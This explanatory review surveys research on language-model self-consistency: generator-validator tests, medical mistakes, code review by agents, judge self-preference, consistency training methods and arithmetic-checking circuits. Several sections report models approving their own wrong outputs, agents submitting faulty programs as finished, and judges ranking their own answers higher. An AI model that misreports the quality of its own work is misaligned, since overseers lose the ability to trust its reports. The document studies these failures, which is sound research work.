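The models clearly did not approve of everything they wrote. Half of the questions are about whether the output is faulty, and a model that never found fault would answer "no" to all of them. Excluding the test on incomplete reasons, the models averaged 0.74 on both the questions about good outputs and the questions about faulty ones.

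Alternatively, a model might tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. It would then confirm both that a valid example is valid and that an invalid one is invalid, so it would score well without judging anything. GPT-4o's results make this a real possibility. It was among the most consistent models here, but it contradicted itself on almost a third of its own examples in the 2025 potemkin study, where always answering "yes" scored no better than guessing. That study also used harder concepts, such as those from game theory, so the comparison is only suggestive.

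Braun found a lean towards answering "no" in English, while *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A ranking of models by self-consistency could therefore partly reflect how readily they say "yes". One way to check would be to ask the same question, such as "Is this valid?", about both the examples meant to be valid and those meant to be invalid.

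### Self-consistency and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then examined whether more self-consistent models are safer to use. They used a set of medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played doctor and patient. Other models identified the doctor's mistakes and wrote short scenarios likely to provoke them again. Medical experts confirmed 215 of these mistakes, and a language model judged whether each tested model repeated them.

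In one scenario, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and wonders whether it is anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms are very consistent with anxiety and advises emergency care if certain warning signs appear. The experts counted this as a mistake because the patient needed urgent safety instructions first.

For 49 medical concepts, such as seizures or triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated how many of the relevant mistakes each model repeated. A mistake that involved several concepts counted as a fraction towards each. They then fitted the equation

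log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × accuracy on a medical exam + β₂ × self-consistency

β₂ is positive if more consistent models repeat more mistakes at the same exam accuracy. The estimate was 1.116, so a model whose self-consistency is 0.2 higher than another's has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. For example, if the less consistent model repeats 70% of the mistakes, the more consistent one would repeat 74% or 75%.

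The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the number of data points suggests. The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but they come from about nine models, since the researchers left out Gemini 3 Pro after Google discontinued access to it. Results from the same model tend to be similar. Two-way clustering, which allows for similarities within each model and within each concept, more than doubled the standard error, from 0.224 to 0.533, and gave p = 0.036. That p-value relies on an approximation that works best with many models. A common adjustment for having only nine gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

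Two further results make the link look fragile:

- When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A model was no more likely to repeat mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. If consistency itself caused mistakes, one would expect to see some sign of it here.
- Without the test on incomplete reasons, the coefficient fell to 0.617 (p = 0.24 with two-way clustering). Almost half of the association therefore depends on the test whose results are hardest to interpret.

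Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that this test resembles the medical mistakes, many of which consist of leaving something important out. But the resemblance alone doesn't explain why higher scores went with more mistakes. Models score well by noticing that their reasoning is incomplete, which should make them less likely to omit a safety warning. Perhaps some models are thorough even when told not to be. They would do badly on the test because their reasons are not incomplete, and they would also leave fewer warnings out of their medical advice.

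Differences between the models could also explain the link in other ways. The exam can hardly capture differences in medical ability, because average accuracy was already 90%. Proniakin and colleagues also kept a scenario only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake, which they acknowledge may explain Gemini's poor result. GPT-5.2 avoided 53% of the mistakes, GPT-4o 15% and Mistral Large 13%. GPT-4o fits the pattern of consistent models making many mistakes. Mistral Large fits it less well, since it made the most mistakes but was one of the less consistent models on the general tests. With nine models, one or two such cases can change the result considerably.

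Endorsement bias could contribute to the link only if models that readily answer "yes" also make more medical mistakes. This is conceivable, since such a model might also agree with a patient who suspects anxiety, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Choosing a model by its self-consistency

The clinical study undermines the rule that, of two models with similar accuracy, the more consistent one is the safer choice, though it doesn't show that developers should prefer less consistent models. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) go further than that rule in *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, arguing that developers should train models to be consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest the more modest step of measuring self-consistency before deployment to flag models that may need human oversight or an outside check.

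A low score is a reasonable cause for concern, but a high score is harder to use. The model may be applying the same wrong standard when it produces an output and when it judges it, and a model that always confirms its own work will never correct it. A developer who wants a model to catch mistakes needs to test it on a mix of real mistakes and correct work.

### Agents that review their own work

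In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well coding agents, which are models that edit and run programs for a user, review code. The researchers collected wrong implementations that ten agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Each of the ten models then reviewed 2,180 programs without knowing which agent wrote them, and could write and run its own tests.

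| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Some models accepted almost every program and others rejected about half, but none was good at telling wrong programs from correct ones. Overall, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

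Some models were more lenient when reviewing their own work. The three OpenAI models accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong programs, but 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models'. The models did not know which programs were theirs, so a likely explanation is that a model that misreads a request when writing a program misreads it the same way when reviewing, which would make it highly consistent with itself but unable to find that mistake.

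These programs are harder to judge than typical code. An agent submitted its program only once it had judged the program correct, usually after running its own tests, so the obvious mistakes had already been fixed.

Self-review can help on fresh drafts. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had models solve 116 programming-contest problems and then review the solutions without running them. Reviewing its own drafts raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 84.5%, as the model repaired 21 programs and broke 6 that had worked. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 3 of its own programs and broke 3, so it stayed at 91.4%. The reviewer also had to write a final program, so some of GPT-5.5's improvement may come from having a second attempt rather than from judging the first one well.

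Using a different model as the reviewer is not always better. Reviews by Opus raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 89.7%, but reviews by GPT-5.5 lowered Opus's to 82.8%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also reports that stronger reviewers scored higher on F1, a measure that rewards finding real defects and penalises false alarms. Lightweight second models scored between 24% and 27%, and the strongest scored about 32%.

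A model's judgment also depends on whether it can see that it wrote the output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests avoid this by using a separate prompt, but an agent that reviews its work in the same conversation can see that the work is its own.

The same problems can arise when a model filters training data it has written. Suppose a developer wants invalid examples of a concept, and has the same model write them and discard any it classifies as valid. Mistral Large classified as invalid only 28% of the examples it had written to be invalid, so it would discard most of them. The developer would need people to check a sample to find out whether the filter was removing bad examples or good ones.

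A model that reviews its own medical advice may check for the wrong thing. In the chest-tightness case, the experts objected that the reply's safety warning was not urgent enough. A check for whether the reply contained a warning would have passed it, because it mentioned emergency care. Mancoridis and Hitzig did not have the models review their medical answers, so their study doesn't show how many such mistakes a review would catch.

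Information from outside the model is more reliably useful. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed code changes by coding agents. When the models were given the official test results, five of the six became better at both catching faulty changes and accepting good ones, and two classified all 122 changes correctly. Structured evidence that nobody had checked made the reviewers catch more faulty changes but also reject more good ones.

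Even very little outside information can help. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 programming requests, each building on the previous work. The agents completed an average of 51% of these series without feedback, and 59% when they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the code. Starting again from the same code without the message did not help. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

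## Answers checked by the model that gave them

Mancoridis and Hitzig's yes-or-no tests can reward a model that simply tends to say "yes". Li and colleagues had already guarded against this in 2023, in the study that coined the term generator-validator consistency. They gave a model a question or a request and then had the same model check the result. Two safeguards kept a validator from scoring well by approving everything:

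- For three tasks, the researchers asked at random for a correct or an incorrect answer. A consistent validator approves what the model wrote as correct and rejects what it wrote as incorrect.
- For the other three, the validator chose between two options, A and B, and the researchers shuffled their order.

A validator that always says "True" or always picks A then scores 50%, the same as guessing.

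| Task | What the generator does | What the validator decides | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds or subtracts numbers of up to five digits | Whether the answer is correct | Correct or incorrect |
| Planning arithmetic | Changes one number in an equation to reach, or miss, a new total | Whether the new equation holds | Correct or incorrect |
| Harmful questions | Replies in a harmless or a harmful way | Whether the reply is harmful | Correct or incorrect |
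| Question answering | Gives a correct and a misleading answer to a trivia question | Which answer is correct | Shuffled options |
| Style | Rewrites a sentence, for example to be funnier | Which version is funnier | Shuffled options |
| Persona | Writes in line with a persona when the task conflicts with it | Which of two personas wrote the text | Shuffled options |

Li and colleagues ran the tests in June 2023, so the scores are for models of that time. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs. Davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca-30B is an early open one.

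| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Question answering | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Persona | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Planning arithmetic | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

(The OpenAI models gave the same stock reply to every harmful question, so those scores are missing.)

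After correction for chance, GPT-3.5 scores 0.58, GPT-4 0.52 and Alpaca 0.20. GPT-4 scores lower than GPT-3.5 mainly because of the persona task. Without that task, GPT-4 would average 82% and GPT-3.5 79%.

In one persona example, the model plays a gun-control advocate and has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms in the United States. It should stay true to the persona, but it writes that this right is critical. The validator then attributes the text to a supporter of the amendment. This counts as inconsistent, although only the generator made a mistake.

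Many of the failures in planning arithmetic probably have the same cause. One problem starts from 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and asks for a change to one number that makes the total 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 works, but finding that takes some searching. Checking a proposal such as 4×7 + 3×11 takes only a short calculation, which gives 61. When Alpaca-30B could write out its steps, it solved 44% of these problems but judged 97% of proposed solutions correctly. Given those two figures, one would expect generator and validator to agree about 71% of the time, and they did so 71.2% of the time. On plain sums, checking can also fail because the model uses partly different circuits to answer and to check.

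### Training on the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues then tried to make Alpaca-30B more consistent with a method they call consistency fine-tuning:

1. The model answers questions and checks its answers, as in the test.
2. The researchers keep only the pairs in which the verdict matches the request.
3. They train the original model to make both parts of each remaining pair more likely, the answer to the question and the verdict on the answer.
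4. The trained model produces a new set of pairs, and the process repeats.

Nobody has to label any answers as right or wrong. The next table gives averages over the six tasks, in per cent.

| | Agreement | Generator quality | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 64 | 80 |
| Trained on all pairs, without filtering | 63 | 64 | 81 |
| First round | 86 | 76 | 87 |
| Second round | 93 | 77 | 88 |
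| Third round | 94 | 74 | 88 |

The paper describes this as a rise in agreement from 60% to 93%. The starting point here is 65% because the model could write out its steps in the two arithmetic tasks. (For the average gains in quality, the paper's summary gives 16% for the generator and 6.3% for the validator, and its main text gives 14% and 6.5%. The averages in the table come from its results for each task.)

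The improvement depended on the filter, since training on all pairs changed almost nothing. It also carried over to writing styles the model had not trained on, where agreement rose from 66% to 87%.

Filtering by agreement works because an answer that passes the check is more likely to be right. On trivia questions, answers in consistent pairs were correct about 10% more often than those in inconsistent pairs. Where the model was much better at one role than the other, training mainly improved the weaker role. On trivia and style, for example, the validator improved but the generator did no better than with unfiltered training.

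### When both halves make the same mistake

Agreement is a useful filter only if the validator approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Let s be the share of right answers it approves and f the share of wrong ones. Then

odds that a kept answer is right = odds before filtering × s / f

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and a validator approves 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the approved answers raises the odds of an answer being right from 7:3 to 28:3, so about 90% of the kept answers are right. If the validator tends to make the same mistakes as the generator and approves 80% of the wrong answers too, the share of right answers stays at 70%. If it approves 90% of the wrong answers, the share falls to about 67%, and training on the kept answers would reinforce the model's mistakes.

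Li and colleagues compare their method to co-training, in which two classifiers use different aspects of the same data and label examples for each other. Co-training works best when the two classifiers make different mistakes. When the same model is both generator and validator, the two will often make the same mistakes because they have the same gaps in knowledge.

The paper notes that a model can agree with itself and be wrong, and cites the gains in accuracy as evidence that this did not happen. That seems right for the first round. But between the first and third rounds, agreement rose by another eight points while the generator got slightly worse.

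The results for planning arithmetic are harder to explain unless the generator and validator share mistakes. After the third round, they agreed 97% of the time. Half of the requests were for a correct solution, so the validator must have approved at least about 94% of the solutions the generator gave to those requests. But the generator solved only 47.5% of the problems in the accuracy test. If the two tests used similar problems and prompts, almost half of its solutions were wrong but the validator approved them. The validator's accuracy was still 96%, so it may have learned to accept the model's own mistakes while still catching other mistakes. Differences between the tests could also explain some of these results.

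A smaller model, Alpaca-7B, became more consistent but not generally better. On the style task, agreement rose from 61% to 82% and the validator improved, but the generator's score fell from 61% to 60%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's initial answers and verdicts were so poor that training on even the pairs that agreed helped little.

### Ranking all candidate answers

Li and colleagues checked only answers that the model had produced, but a model that acts as a judge also has to assess answers it would rarely give. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues therefore require agreement across a whole set of candidates, not just on single answers. The validator should be more confident in answers to which the generator assigns higher probability.

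Gemma-2-2B fails this test on poodles. When asked whether poodles are mammals, it prefers "Yes", but it gives "mammal" a low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". This example ranks 554th by that probability.

The researchers measure the gap by correlating the validator's log-odds with the generator's. The log-odds are log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the answer's first token. Because the correlation rises even if both merely tend to give correct answers higher log-odds than incorrect ones, the researchers also calculate it among correct answers alone. On questions about categories, such as the poodle one, Gemma's correlation was 0.76 over all candidates and 0.55 among the correct ones. On trivia, where all the candidates were correct, it was only 0.19.

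To close the gap, RankAlign trains the validator to follow the generator. It takes two question-answer pairs to which the generator gives clearly different probabilities, at least a factor of 12 apart. Call the likelier one w and the other l. The training loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss is small when the validator is more inclined to say "Yes" to w. For example, if the generator finds "insect" much more likely for bees than "mammal" for poodles, training pushes the validator to be surer about the bees.

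Correlation rose by an average of 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. This is the increase in correlation, not a share of the gap, although the paper's summary says that the method closes the gap by 31.8%. Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 on categories and from 0.19 to 0.57 on trivia.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as mild, but some of the validators' yes-or-no verdicts became useless. On trivia, the share of correct answers that the validator approved fell from 64% to 40% for Gemma, from 100% to 5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 64% to zero for the instruction-tuned Llama. The training loss depends only on how the validator ranks the answers, so training can make "Yes" less likely for every answer without penalty. A developer could still use the ranking, but a user who asks the instruction-tuned Llama whether a correct answer is right will get the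 answer "No".

After a version of consistency fine-tuning, Gemma approved 99.9% of its own trivia answers, up from 81%, but its correlation barely moved, from 0.19 to 0.20. All the trivia answers in the training data were correct, so the model may just have learned to say "Yes", and the count of approvals had no safeguard against that.

### Why a rare answer is not a wrong one

RankAlign trains the validator to imitate the generator, but the generator also gives a low probability to correct answers that people seldom mention, so the validator will learn to score them low. This may be why, on categories, Gemma's validator became slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones even as its correlation with the generator rose.

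Rodriguez and colleagues addressed this in July 2026 with a method called FLORA, which uses the corrected score that subtracts the log-probability of giving the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. They derive it from an idealised agent that is unsure which answers to a question are correct. The agent has in mind many possible lists of correct answers and gives each list a probability. For an answer y, let

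V = the total probability of the lists that include y

An ideal validator would report V as its confidence that y is correct.

When asked for a correct answer, the agent draws a list according to these probabilities and names something on it. It can name y only if the list includes y. Let a be the average probability of naming y in those cases. The probability of giving y is then

G = V × a

When asked for an incorrect answer, the agent names something that is missing from the list it drew. Let b be the average probability of naming y when y is missing. Then

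W = (1 − V) × b

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (b / a)

The left side is the validator's odds. The factors a and b reflect how readily the agent says y at all. If a common word is about equally common under both requests, b / a is close to 1, and taking logarithms gives

validator log-odds ≈ log G − log W

The table applies this to the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", with invented probabilities.

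| Answer | G (asked for a correct answer) | W (asked for an incorrect answer) | G / W | Corrected score | Implied V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Oganesson | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05 |

The model outputs helium a hundred times as often as oganesson under either request, so both get the same corrected score. Hydrogen, which is not a noble gas, has a higher raw probability than oganesson but a much lower corrected score.

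Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure b / a directly. It doesn't have to be exactly 1. There are far more wrong answers than right ones, so b may be smaller than a for every answer. If it is smaller by the same factor each time, all the scores for a question shift equally and their order stays the same. The correction is less reliable when the factor varies. A model asked for a wrong noble gas will probably name another element and hardly ever say "Tuesday", so W is tiny for "Tuesday" and its corrected score can be too high.

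The researchers also use a cheaper correction, which replaces W with the probability of the answer when the model sees no question at all.

### Training the generator to follow the validator

FLORA reverses RankAlign's direction by training the generator to follow the validator, because the researchers chose tasks on which the validator is the stronger half. It takes two answers to the same question that the validator rates clearly differently. With s for the corrected score, y⁺ for the answer the validator prefers and y⁻ for the other, the loss is

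loss = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) + λ_G × L_G + λ_V × L_V

L_G is low when the generator gives high probability to answers labelled correct, and L_V is low when the validator judges labelled answers correctly. The weights λ_G and λ_V set how much each term counts. Both terms apply only to labelled answers. The method also drops any pair in which a label contradicts the validator's preference, because training on that pair would make a correct answer less likely or an incorrect one more likely.

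In the noble gas example, the validator should score oganesson higher than hydrogen. With raw probabilities, the first term of the loss would be log 3, or about 1.1, and training would push the model to generate oganesson more often. With corrected scores, the term is only about 0.005, because the model already ranks the two correctly.

The tasks were following detailed instructions, writing Python functions and naming members of categories. For the Python task, the researchers put all variable names in the correct solutions into capitals, which makes them unusual but still correct. For each method, the table gives the generator's AUROC (the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one) and the correlation with the validator, both multiplied by 100. All methods use corrected scores in the test.

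| | Instructions (Gemma-2-9B) | Python (Gemma-4-31B) | Categories (Gemma-2-9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.2 / 35.5 | 72.9 / 22.4 | 81.2 / 48.0 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 58.7 / 0.8 | 74.9 / 49.0 | 85.3 / 50.8 |
| RankAlign | 74.9 / 29.9 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 91.6 / 75.2 |
| FLORA, "incorrect answer" prompt | 60.8 / 34.4 | 94.2 / 76.3 | 92.3 / 72.2 |
| FLORA, no-question correction | 85.1 / 62.8 | 92.2 / 66.8 | 92.5 / 73.8 |

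The best version of FLORA beat the next-best method by about 27 points of correlation on both instructions (62.8 against 35.5) and Python (76.3 against 49.0). The gain on instructions may be only about 19 points, because elsewhere the paper reports a correlation of 44.0 for the untrained model on this task with the same correction.

The "incorrect answer" prompt, which follows the derivation more closely, made Gemma worse at ranking responses to instructions. Asking for a response that breaks the instructions may not produce the probabilities that the theory needs. RankAlign has a slightly higher correlation than FLORA on categories, and ordinary training on labelled examples gave Qwen-3.5-9B a better AUROC on Python than FLORA did (94.1 against 88.9).

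Correcting the model's scores closes part of the gap without any training. On instructions, using corrected scores instead of raw probabilities raised the untrained model's AUROC from 57.5 to 81.0. During training, the correction mattered most for Python, where leaving it out lowered the correlation from 76.3 to 60.2. On the other two tasks, the drop was less than two points.

The accuracy of FLORA's validators rose from 71% to as much as 88% on Python and fell by two or three points at most on categories. But the method uses some labelled answers, which consistency fine-tuning does not need. The researchers also scored fixed sets of candidates, so they did not show that users would receive better answers.

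### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that checks its own answers could also judge them differently from other models' answers. It might rate them higher than they deserve (self-preference) or miss mistakes it would catch in another model's answers (self-blindness).

Recent models do rank their own answers unusually high. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The measure is

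bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers about second on average, while the others ranked them about fifth. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, but the others already ranked its answers second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them any higher.

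The physicians' review is not finished, so the study has no correct ranking to compare with. One would also expect some of this bias from a consistent model. If a model thinks a good answer discusses side effects, it will probably discuss them in its own answers and rank such answers highly. Other judges may value something else, and neither side is necessarily wrong.

Criteria that a program can check avoid this problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, such as a test of a program. It divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On programming problems, this ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of twelve judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 1.8) and GPT-5 (about 20). On simple instructions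 such as "no commas", it was clearly above 1 for only two judges.

The ratio of 20 makes the problem look worse than it is. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely passed a failure. Its own failures also came from problems it found hard, while weaker models failed on many problems that GPT-5 could solve. A judge can more easily spot mistakes on problems it can solve. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, and that a panel of judges from different companies reduces it but doesn't remove it.

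Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much the difficulty of a question contributes to a judge's apparent preference for its own answers. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to prefer its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. If the judge was just as likely to prefer this one, the preference came from uncertainty about the question and not from favouring itself.

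By this test, 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured came from uncertainty, and 10.4% remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to exam questions a 62% chance of being the better answer, but gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. The 19-point difference was the real bias. GPT-4 judged its own inferior news summaries more harshly than it judged other models'. Most of the models in the study date from 2023 to 2025, so the 10.4% may not hold for newer ones. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also uses controls, comparing judges with human ratings and with six unrelated judges, and finds that most of the judges it tests favour answers from their own model or a related one.

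Some of a model's preference for its own answers may come from style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that no model wrote any text. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

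In the study by Chae and colleagues, a bias returned when the prompt labelled the selections. The models scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". The effect was the same whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. A model may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself as readily as the words "your own". The judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues also compared eight answers side by side, while Chae and colleagues had theirs score one selection at a time.

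### Missing one's own mistakes

Self-blindness is more directly a problem for models that review their own work. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find errors in step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings. Of the six models that judged both their own reasoning and that of others, only two did better on their own. The two models whose performance dropped most on their own reasoning, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, were also the best open models at finding errors overall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may be less able to reject assumptions it has already made. But a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to find, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

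*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows a model the same error either in a message from someone else or as part of the model's own unfinished output. Models often correct the error in someone else's message but carry on when it is in their own output. The benchmark's measure of this blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models, and notes that adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but did not check for them.

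*Self-Correction Bench* links this to training data that contain few examples of writers correcting a mistake midway. Putting the answer in a new prompt and asking the model to judge it, as Li and colleagues did, should therefore help with mistakes that the model would recognise in someone else's work. It won't help if the model repeats the mistake when it works out the answer for the check.

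## Arithmetic, where the two abilities use different circuits

A model may miss a mistake in an answer because it would make the same mistake itself, but small models also miss wrong sums that they would never produce. To find out why, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied the internal workings of four open models. These have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than frontier models have.

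### One number wrong, or two

Each prompt asks whether a piece of reasoning is valid or invalid. A typical one has three parts:

- **Problem:** Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. How many does she have now?
- **Reasoning:** 5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 13 apples.
- **Answer:** The above reasoning is

The model has to continue with "valid" or "invalid". The mistake can be in the equation, as here, or in the final number (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples). In a third version, the same wrong number appears in both places (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples).

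The researchers paired each faulty solution with a correct one and counted a pair as right only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and a model that always answers "valid" would get none. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Equation wrong | Final number wrong | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
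| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

The version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics was almost perfect when the two numbers differed, and the worst of the four when they matched. Yet all four models predicted the correct result 100% of the time when the text stopped at the equals sign, as in "5 + 8 =".

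### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (28 in the Qwen models). Each layer adds to the token's current state, which is a long list of numbers. Attention heads do some of this work by bringing in information from earlier tokens. A circuit is the small part of this network that produces the model's behaviour on one task.

To test whether a component belongs to the circuit for detecting errors, researchers can swap its activations, the numbers it outputs, between two prompts:

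1. They run the model on a faulty solution, which it calls invalid, and save the component's activations.
2. They run it on the matching correct solution, which it calls valid.
3. They run the correct solution again, but replace the component's activations with the saved ones.

If the verdict moves towards "invalid", the component influences whether the model detects the error. Doing this for every connection in the network would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used an estimate:

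estimated effect = (activation with the error − activation without it) × slope

The slope is how much the model's preference between the two verdicts changes when the activation changes slightly. The researchers kept adding the connections with the largest effects until the resulting circuit reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's preference. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

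For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit for detecting a wrong final number had 53 connections, 49 of which were also in the circuit for detecting a wrong equation. The model therefore seems to detect both errors in much the same way.

### Heads that match digits

Many of the important connections involve what the researchers call consistency heads, which compare the number in the equation with the final number. Qwen reads 13 as two tokens, "1" and "3". One head in layer 12 strongly links the digits of the two numbers where they match:

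- If the solution gives 16 and then 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3.
- If it gives 13 twice, the head links both pairs of digits.
- If it gives 16 twice, the head also links both pairs, just as it does for a correct solution.

This explains why the models miss a repeated error. The heads detect whether the two numbers match, but matching numbers can both be the wrong sum of 5 and 8.

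To test this, the researchers took solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which only the equation was wrong. All four models then detected significantly more of the repeated errors. These heads can therefore change the verdict, but the experiment probably exaggerates their normal influence, because the researchers also multiplied the replacement patterns by between 3.1 and 3.4.

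### The result arrives too late

The circuits that calculate the sum are mostly in the higher layers, while the checking happens mainly in the middle layers. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a check in layer 12 cannot use a result that the model calculates in layer 22.

Bertolazzi and colleagues confirmed this order with probes, simple classifiers trained to read the correct sum from the model's state at a given layer. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. Phi-3 was the only model for which the probes were substantially accurate in the middle layers. It also caught more repeated errors than any other model, as one would expect if an earlier result helps the check. But the probes were also moderately accurate in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest repeated errors.

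A study of Gemma-2-2B also found that results appear late. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the model sums of three-digit numbers and trained probes to read the first digit of the correct result. Probes could read the numbers to be added as early as layer 5, but they could read the result reliably only in deeper layers. Their accuracy there was over 90%, although the model's own answer was wrong in half of the test cases. Other probes predicted whether the model's answer would be right, with accuracy close to chance in the early layers and over 90% in the later ones. The model therefore has information that could expose a mistake, but only in its later layers.

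If the timing is the problem, giving the checking layers the result earlier should help. Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen's layer 22 state at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the layer 1 state at the second digit. The model is about to predict the second digit when it processes the first, so the layer 22 state should contain the correct digit, 3. The lower layers can then compare that 3 with the 6 written in the equation.

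Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, from 12% to more than 90%. The model still had to accept the correct solution in each pair, so it could not have reached that accuracy by rejecting everything. Its accuracy when only the equation was wrong did not fall much. Similar interventions produced large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3 but a more modest gain in Llama. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the simplicity of their method.

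### How far this generalises

The study covers only the addition of two single-digit numbers with a two-digit result. Checking a proof or a legal argument may work differently. Even within arithmetic, the digit-matching heads don't explain ChatGPT's rejection of "7+8=15", because that prompt contains only one result and nothing to match it with.

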